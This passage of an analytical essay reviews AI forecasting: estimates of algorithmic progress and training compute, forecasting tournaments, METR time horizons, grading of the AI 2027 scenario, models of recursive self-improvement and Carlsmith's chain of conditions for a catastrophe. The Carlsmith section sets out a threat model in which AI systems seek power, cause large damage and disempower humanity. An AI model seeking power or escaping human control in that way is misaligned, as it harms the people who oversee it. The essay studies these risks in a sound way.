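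The highest estimates measure a different quantity, which is how quickly developers cut the computing needed to match a capability level that someone has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a median cut across capability levels of 16-fold per year between 2023 and 2025, and a weighted average of 60-fold. Its overall forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

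Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. An essay from Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of an earlier model's capability with 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but it does not by itself create new ones, which Cotra's model requires.

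The table shows what each rate would imply if computing grew 3.6-fold a year from 2020 and the gap were twelve orders of magnitude.

| Estimate | What it covers | Algorithmic gain per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Image classifiers, adjusted downwards | 1.3-fold | 18 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 12 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models on many tests | 6-fold | 9 |
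| Epoch AI essay | Best guess for all stages of training | 10-fold | 8 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 5 |

At the highest rate, transformative AI would have been affordable in 2025. Either the catch-up rate is the wrong input for this model, it did not apply in earlier years, or the requirement is much more than twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Replacing Cotra's 1.3 with the latest published number could therefore introduce an error as large as the old one.

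Even the choice of 10-fold rests on judgment. The Epoch AI essay gives it an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, and according to the essay the best guess might change from day to day. Some methods produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute of Grok 4, a comparable model released about a month earlier. If that five-fold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be 5¹², or more than 200 million.

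The essay also questions whether "algorithmic progress" is the right name, since much of the gain may come from better training data. Some innovations also save more compute as training runs get larger. In one experiment, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, though that is about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

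If the gains from better algorithms grow with scale, a forecaster cannot treat computing and algorithms as separate factors and multiply them. Measured algorithmic progress will slow when growth in computing slows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this effect matters in principle but argues that its size depends on how companies measure progress. He thinks they compare algorithms every few months, in which case the effect is small.

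### Anthropic's disclosure

The computing figures are also less reliable than they look, because companies usually keep them secret and outsiders have to estimate them. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released some of the missing data and wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the training compute behind Claude models had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new records.

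According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the limit. Anthropic may also be unusual, since it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

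If training compute grew 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP, it would reach about 2 × 10²⁶ by 2026. Under the older assumption of 2.8-fold growth, it would reach about 5 × 10²⁵. The Claude models that Kaplan described fall below the first figure and may be near the second. Cotra and Davidson could therefore have been closer on computing, and even further off on algorithms, than Crox's comparison suggests.

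Companies can keep buying more computing power even when individual training runs grow slowly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending also covers experiments and answering users, so it is a poor measure of the cost of one training run.

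Reinforcement learning also makes algorithmic progress harder to measure. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. An estimate of algorithmic progress in pretraining alone would miss that improvement.

Overestimating training compute can leave a forecast of effective compute unchanged. Suppose that a new model used a third of the computing that outsiders had assumed, while their figure for a model two years older was correct. They then overestimated the yearly growth in computing by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. But they underestimated the yearly gain from algorithms by the same factor, because the new model reached its capability with less computing. The growth in effective compute, which is the product of the two, is therefore unchanged. The correction matters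 more for forecasts of what happens when budgets stop growing. If algorithms supply more of the growth, a limit on spending will delay AI by less, provided that algorithms can keep improving without ever larger training runs.

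## How panels, trend lines and scenarios have forecast AI since 2022

Nobody can yet score a forecast of transformative AI, but since 2022 forecasters have also predicted results due within a few years, such as test scores, company revenues and the date of a mathematical breakthrough. Many of those results are now known. Some questions have numerical forecasts from a panel, a trend line and a detailed scenario, so one outcome tests all three methods.

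### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 89 experts and 80 superforecasters estimated long-range threats to humanity and also answered short-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

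| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost about half what it did.

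Over all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering on their own subjects, and both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did not beat two formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the whole group's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

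The questions were easy for the formulas because many concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The published comparison also pools AI questions with those on climate and weapons, so we can't tell from it how well a trend line would have done on AI alone.

### Spending and algorithms

Hadshar made a closer comparison between the tournament's forecasts and the inputs to a model that Epoch AI released in May 2023. That model resembles Cotra's, but it estimates the computing requirement from the measured performance of language models instead of from biology. Epoch AI took the model's inputs from past trends.

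| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 1.6- to 4.5-fold |
| Median date of transformative AI, using these inputs | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |

On spending, the trend was much closer. The study of training costs described earlier found growth of 2.4-fold a year from 2016, an annual increase of 140 per cent, which is above even Epoch AI's range. The tournament's rates are averages out to 2050, so they should be lower than the rate for the next few years. But at 11 per cent a year, spending would take those 26 years to rise fifteenfold, compared with about three years at 2.4-fold a year.

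Some teams argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting spending and that text to train on was running short. One team noted that OpenAI's 2018 trend implied a training run of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion by 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost under $5 million. After that trend failed, the forecasters expected the lull that followed to last. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five months after the tournament closed.

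The result on algorithms is less clear. The later estimate of threefold a year for pretraining lies inside Epoch AI's range and outside the other two. But the organisers had asked about the efficiency of image classifiers, the measure that also misled Cotra. Extending that trend exactly would have given 1.7-fold a year, barely above the experts' upper figure. So most of the shortfall came from the choice of measure, and the forecasters' judgment added a smaller error in the same direction. Epoch AI could also draw on research published after the tournament.

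Hadshar also reports that Epoch AI's model, when given the superforecasters' own inputs, puts the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 53 per cent, defined as world output growing by more than 15 per cent in a year. Asked directly, the superforecasters said 3.75 per cent. For the experts, the two figures were 65 and 16 per cent. The forecasters may have rejected the model's assumption that enough computing brings explosive growth, as many economists would. If so, their disagreement with Epoch AI was mostly about economics, and better data on chips would not have settled it.

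### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences several times since 2016. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the 2023 respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Respondents a year earlier had given 2060. Such dates also depend on the analyst, because each respondent supplies only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning these pairs into one curve takes several judgments.

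AI has since reached one of the milestones, solving a Millennium Prize problem. These problems are famous unsolved questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar reward. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem of this kind. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in December 2024 more than a thousand of them gave a median date of about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. The 2024 survey implied a wait of 29 years and the actual wait was 21 months, so the forecast was off by a factor of about 17.

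A median is not a claim that earlier dates are impossible, and this is a single event. But AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October, so the result was no fluke. Nor did people see it coming as it got closer:

- In 2025 the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.
- Todd, who is more bullish than most, gave 7 per cent for the end of 2027.
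- In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters put the chance for that year at 5 per cent.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Another group did much better. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI published the results. The starting scores below include those of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

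| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

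Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact and one was too high. The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the starting figure was out of date. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed two- to threefold growth, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct starting figure. Revenue grew 4.8-fold.

These forecasters were not typical experts. Most came through social media and a newsletter, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. They also forecast only one year ahead. Those who expected such machines after 2030 did at least as well, so belief in fast progress does not explain the group's accuracy. Following the tests closely and knowing the latest scores probably helped more.

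LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of scientists, executives, economists and superforecasters, underestimated progress on a set of very hard programming problems. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent within weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than expected. The test was small, and 33 per cent meant solving five of its fifteen problems.

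In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Executives of AI companies slightly overestimated progress. Todd judged that a reader would have done well by assuming that whatever executives promised in six months would take 6 to 18 months, though this rule was found in hindsight.

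Todd's formal forecasts had the same bias as the panels'. Three outcomes fell inside his ranges, and two came much sooner than he had allowed for. He expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment.

### Percentages and straight lines

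Todd blames some of his errors on treating all percentage points as equal. On a test that AI mostly fails, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is a doubling, so it is more like a rise from 10 to 20 than one from 10 to 12. The reverse happens near the top of the scale, because few unsolved problems remain.

A common remedy is to extend the logarithm of the odds instead of the score p itself:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t

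Suppose a score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent in six months. A straight line adds two points every half-year and reaches 14 per cent after three years. If the odds keep doubling instead, the score reaches 57 per cent after three years and 91 per cent eighteen months later. The score gains about 17 points in half a year in the middle of that climb, and a forecaster who extended that pace would expect a perfect score far too soon.

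Using log-odds does not make up for having too little data. At the end of 2024, the best score on FrontierMath was 2 per cent before o3 and 24 per cent after it, and a year later it was 41 per cent. Starting from 24, both the straight line and the log-odds rule forecast about 54 per cent for September 2026. Starting from 2, the straight line forecasts 68 per cent and the log-odds rule 89. The choice of starting point mattered more than the choice of formula, and all four forecasts were below the actual score of 94 per cent.

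### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, avoids the ceiling of a percentage by measuring the length of task that a system can complete. It pays skilled people to do software and research tasks and records how long the successful ones take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that each task's length is the geometric mean of those times. AI systems then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of the form

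chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. An 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times in five. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works. The 50 per cent horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and nearly two hours for o3 in 2025.

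The horizons have grown roughly exponentially, since they lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release dates. The estimated growth rate depends on the start date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for systems released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Combined scores on many other tests also began to rise faster from about April 2024, as described earlier, and Epoch AI finds that METR's horizons grew 40 per cent faster from October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

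In early 2025 it was hard to know whether the faster rate would last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) notes that the estimate rested on six data points. Todd often set his forecasts halfway between the old and new trends, but progress stayed on the new one.

Cotra made a similar choice, which she describes in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). On 14 January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. She forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, slightly above what the long-run trend implied, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. METR's three rates would have given these figures:

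| Doubling time | Fitted to | Horizon at the end of 2026, from five hours in mid-January |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019–2025 | 17 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 32 hours |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 77 hours |

Averaging the fastest and slowest rates gives 37 hours. If the fast trend holds, the error compounds, and that forecast is too low by a factor of two after one year and more than four after two years. Such caution is often wise, since growth in national incomes, for example, usually falls back towards the mean, and a forecaster with six data points has little reason to trust them fully. Cotra's mistake was more in the range than in the median. Someone who thinks each trend equally likely should give the fast one a large probability, but its forecast of 77 hours was far above the level to which Cotra gave a one-in-five chance.

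By February, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She had placed third among the 421 participants in the 2025 survey.

In April and May 2026, the LEAP panel forecast slower growth in the 80 per cent horizon than even METR's slowest trend implied. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. METR's slowest trend, a doubling every 196 days, gives 3.7 hours, though METR measured that rate on the 50 per cent horizon. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

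### What a time horizon leaves out

The level of METR's time horizons is much less certain than their growth. For Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its ablest people, because those tasks would then look too short.

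Long software tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizon estimates on METR's scale with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If both horizons grew at the same pace, OpenAI's would lag the estimates by about five doublings, or 15 months at the fastest rate. But Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. Extending the benchmark trend would then mislead readers about office work even if it predicted the benchmark accurately, which is another example of the wrong-link failure.

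METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially but that AI remained weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

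### AI 2027 and its grading

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over coding and then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. It contains dozens of dated, checkable claims. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, scored it by pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). A score of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

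They estimated in February 2026 that progress on the quantitative predictions was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July. Counting from April 2025, the events the scenario placed in 2027, its final year, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 at the first pace, and between mid-2027 and late 2028 at the second. The scenario was therefore too fast by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. That is much smaller than the researchers' factor of 17, although a one-year check on many indicators is an easier test than predicting the date of one breakthrough.

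Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was forecast to reach 85 per cent by mid-2025 but reached 74.5. The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, and averaging over single predictions instead gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84.

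Critics focused on the timelines model behind the scenario. It allowed for faster-than-exponential growth, with each doubling of the time horizon taking less time than the one before. The blogger titotal objected in 2025 that this assumption produced an early date almost regardless of the data. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/0.1 = 40 months, wherever it started. It reaches a month of work in 22 months if it starts at one hour, and in 35 months if it starts at one second. At a constant four months per doubling, getting there from one second would take 77 months.

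Cotra gives a reason to expect some such acceleration. Month-long projects usually split into shorter pieces, so an AI system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much longer projects without any new ability, though she doubts this will fully work. Her argument supports considering a curve that bends upwards, but it does not establish whether each doubling should take 10 per cent less time than the last or 2 per cent less, and the forecast date depends on that figure.

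Lifland and Kokotajlo also acknowledge that the curve on a published graph did not match their model. By their grading, actual horizons advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. They have since built a new model, and say its forecast would have fallen between that trajectory and the curve.

By November the forecast had moved in the other direction. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the increase. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI's contribution to research, which was behind the scenario in February, is now five months ahead of it, and forecasts fully automated AI research in 2027. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times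 the historical rate, so much of the new forecast depends on one uncertain input.

*AI 2027* has done worse outside technology. In the scenario, China merges its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but Nardo (2026) notes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Nardo finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. It was right about chatbots, reasoning in written steps and the size of training runs, but mostly wrong about propaganda and online politics, for which there was no trend line to extend.

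### One mistake or many

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work on other subjects seem to fail on it. His evidence is that the best forecasters have underestimated AI every year, though he adds that some experts see no problem.

There is a good statistical case for their view. AI systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and Epoch AI suggests that a single underlying capability may explain this. A forecaster who misjudges that capability will be wrong on every test at once. If n errors have an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

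n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty missed forecasts count as about two.

The tournament's four AI questions show how much correlation between questions matters. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about one in 32,000, which would discredit almost any method. If one factor drove all four, the chance of them all happening could be as high as 2.3 per cent, the lowest of the four probabilities. That would still be an embarrassing miss, but good forecasters should expect a few like it over a career. For the experts, the corresponding figures are one in 500 and 8.6 per cent.

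Correlation explains why forecasts missed together within one year better than it explains why they kept missing in later years. The LEAP panel in 2026 knew how the earlier forecasts had turned out and started from current scores, but still set its medians below the slow trend. The years are not fully independent either, because the unexpected acceleration of 2024 and its persistence could have caused most of the recent errors. Still, a forecaster who has been too low several times in a row can correct for it, and Todd says his forecasts improved once he did.

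The forecasts have erred in both directions. Open Philanthropy examined an earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing and in the number of publications. The 2025 survey's forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified scores and for public concern about AI, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than has occurred. The consistent underestimates have been of test scores, mathematics and revenue, and most came from people who expected fast growth to slow down.

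Recent trends were usually the better guide to those quantities. But the trend lines also share errors, because time horizons, capability indexes and revenue have all depended on the same few companies buying more computing and improving the same training methods. If that process falters, forecasts based on these trends will all be too high, and their earlier agreement will have been as weak a sign of accuracy as the panels' agreement was.

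## Using rough models in AI strategy

Forecasts of test scores and revenues can be checked within a year or two. People who fund safety research, run AI companies or write AI laws also need answers that can't be checked until much later, if ever, and they often get them from rough models. The table lists five of their questions, each with the most closely related evidence that anyone has scored.

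| Question | Usual model | Closest scored evidence | Untested step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI match people at most work? | Gap divided by growth rate | Forecasts of benchmarks one or two years ahead | From benchmarks to ordinary work |
| How fast will AI improve once it does AI research? | Feedback equation | One company's progress over a year | Research with hardly any people |
| How likely is a catastrophe? | Product of conditional probabilities | Forecasts of AI capability | Almost everything after capability |
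| Which AI models should a law cover? | Training compute as a stand-in for danger | Test scores at a given compute | From test scores to harm |
| What would a pause or a new law change? | Any of these with one input altered | Almost none | The whole comparison |

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that some of these questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve only when it is too late to use the answer. Forecasters can substitute questions that resolve sooner, but those are seldom relevant to a decision. For example, the first question in one tournament on AI progress was how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030.

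### A model of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up as a result. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. L is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L stays fixed and β is above zero, the percentage growth of A slows over time. Farming and semiconductors fit this pattern, since steady progress in both has taken more and more researchers.

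Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In the simplest case, doubling A also doubles the effective number of AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A and

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

where k is a constant. The result depends on r = λ/β, the return to research. If r is above one, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas, and growth is hyperbolic, as in the population equation of 1960. If r is below one, growth slows down even though AI does all the work. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

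| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12.3 years | keeps slowing |
| 0.95 | 4% longer | 5.9 years | keeps slowing |
| 1 | the same | 5.0 years | exponential |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 4.3 years | infinite after 15 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years | infinite after 4.6 years |

When r crosses one, the eventual shape of the curve changes completely, but the first few years change only a little. For a five-year plan, the difference between 0.8 and 0.95 matters more than the difference between 0.95 and 1.05. As with population, the infinities should not be taken literally. Cunningham and colleagues expect r to change along the way. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50 per cent efficient, AI can double its efficiency only once, and further gains have to come from something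 else.

Published estimates of r disagree. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses yearly growth rates, in natural logarithms, of 1.1 for algorithms, 1.3 for research compute and 0.85 for labour. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third, inputs grow by 1.15 a year, and dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.95. But with a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers add only labour, so the feedback is a third as strong, at about 0.3.

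Cunningham and colleagues, who calibrate their model differently, calculate that the feedback sustains itself if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers' reports imply a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, roughly three-fifths of the threshold, and the figure has been rising. The crucial unknown in both calculations is how far clever researchers can make up for scarce computing power. One attempt to estimate this from the relative prices of labour and compute was inconclusive.

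### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models gained points on the company's version of the capability index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It adds that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4.

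METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused most of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check either conclusion.

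Most informed guesses had been lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

A doubled pace of progress does not show whether r is above one, because a useful new tool can double k once without changing the exponent λ − β. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues more generally that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback, and that feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration.

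Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, built a rough model on METR's estimate to calculate how much faster researchers must be working. If overall progress doubles while training compute grows at its old pace, better algorithms have to supply the whole increase. With the earlier estimates of 3.6-fold yearly growth in compute and 3-fold in algorithms, algorithmic progress has to run about 3.2 times as fast as before. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 times. She then assumed that labour and experiments each have an exponent of one half, so labour has to speed up by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Because ideas have become harder to find, she settled on perhaps 10 times.

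Labour's exponent is a guess. If it is one third, as in the lower estimate of r, the speed-up is 2 to 3 cubed, or 8 to 27 times. Kwa (2026) started instead from the code that Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as much as in 2021–2024, and used standard economic assumptions to estimate a speed-up of more than 2 times. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's model, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the code figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which matches Cotra's figure, but METR (2026) had found that an earlier survey of them provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its size and wording.

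Estimates of even the quantity that outsiders have examined most closely range from just over 2 to 27. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on r, and METR's public figures are not enough to settle the question.

### Carlsmith's six conditions

Estimates of catastrophe are further from any measurement. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith listed six conditions for an AI catastrophe by 2070 and estimated the probability of each one if all the earlier ones hold:

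| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
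| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1 per cent. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8 per cent. Few people could justify choosing 65 per cent over 55 or 75, yet the high result is almost seven times the low one. Changes to the low probabilities affect the product most. Adding ten points to a 40 per cent step raises it by a quarter, while adding ten to the 80 per cent step raises it by an eighth. Carlsmith later revised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The reviewers of his report gave estimates from far below 1 per cent to more than 75 per cent.

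Only the first condition has much of a forecasting record, and 65 per cent now looks low for a date as late as 2070. Raising it to 95 per cent brings Carlsmith's overall estimate to 7.5 per cent, so better forecasts of AI capability would change his answer by less than half. The reviewers would still disagree about the other conditions.

Forecasters who use long chains can also easily forget that each step assumes the earlier ones have happened. In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50 per cent chance at each, and got 2 per cent, but Trump won. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chances at the fifth should be higher. Carlsmith allowed for this by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps, but it is hard to judge a fifth step as if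 four doubtful things had already happened.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability can be justified by past cases, by a theory or by subjective judgment. An insurer can count past car accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Human extinction by AI has no past cases and no such theory, which leaves only subjective judgment. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, and months of debate did little to close the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government has to justify restrictions to citizens who may reasonably reject the estimate behind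 them.

They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of accuracy on small probabilities. *Hurdles of using forecasting* gives a supporting example. If a catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, then until one happens, a forecaster who always says "almost zero" will score better than one who says 2 per cent. There is about a two-thirds chance that twenty years will pass without one, so the worse forecaster would probably still be ahead by then.

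One reply is that a government has to estimate the risk anyway, since leaving AI unregulated also makes sense only if the risk is small enough. This is true, but it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. Another reply is that the alternatives may be worse. *Hurdles of using forecasting* accepts that forecasting has many of the same weaknesses, but warns that scenario planning could assume even more about how events will unfold, and judges that forecasting does reasonably well by comparison.

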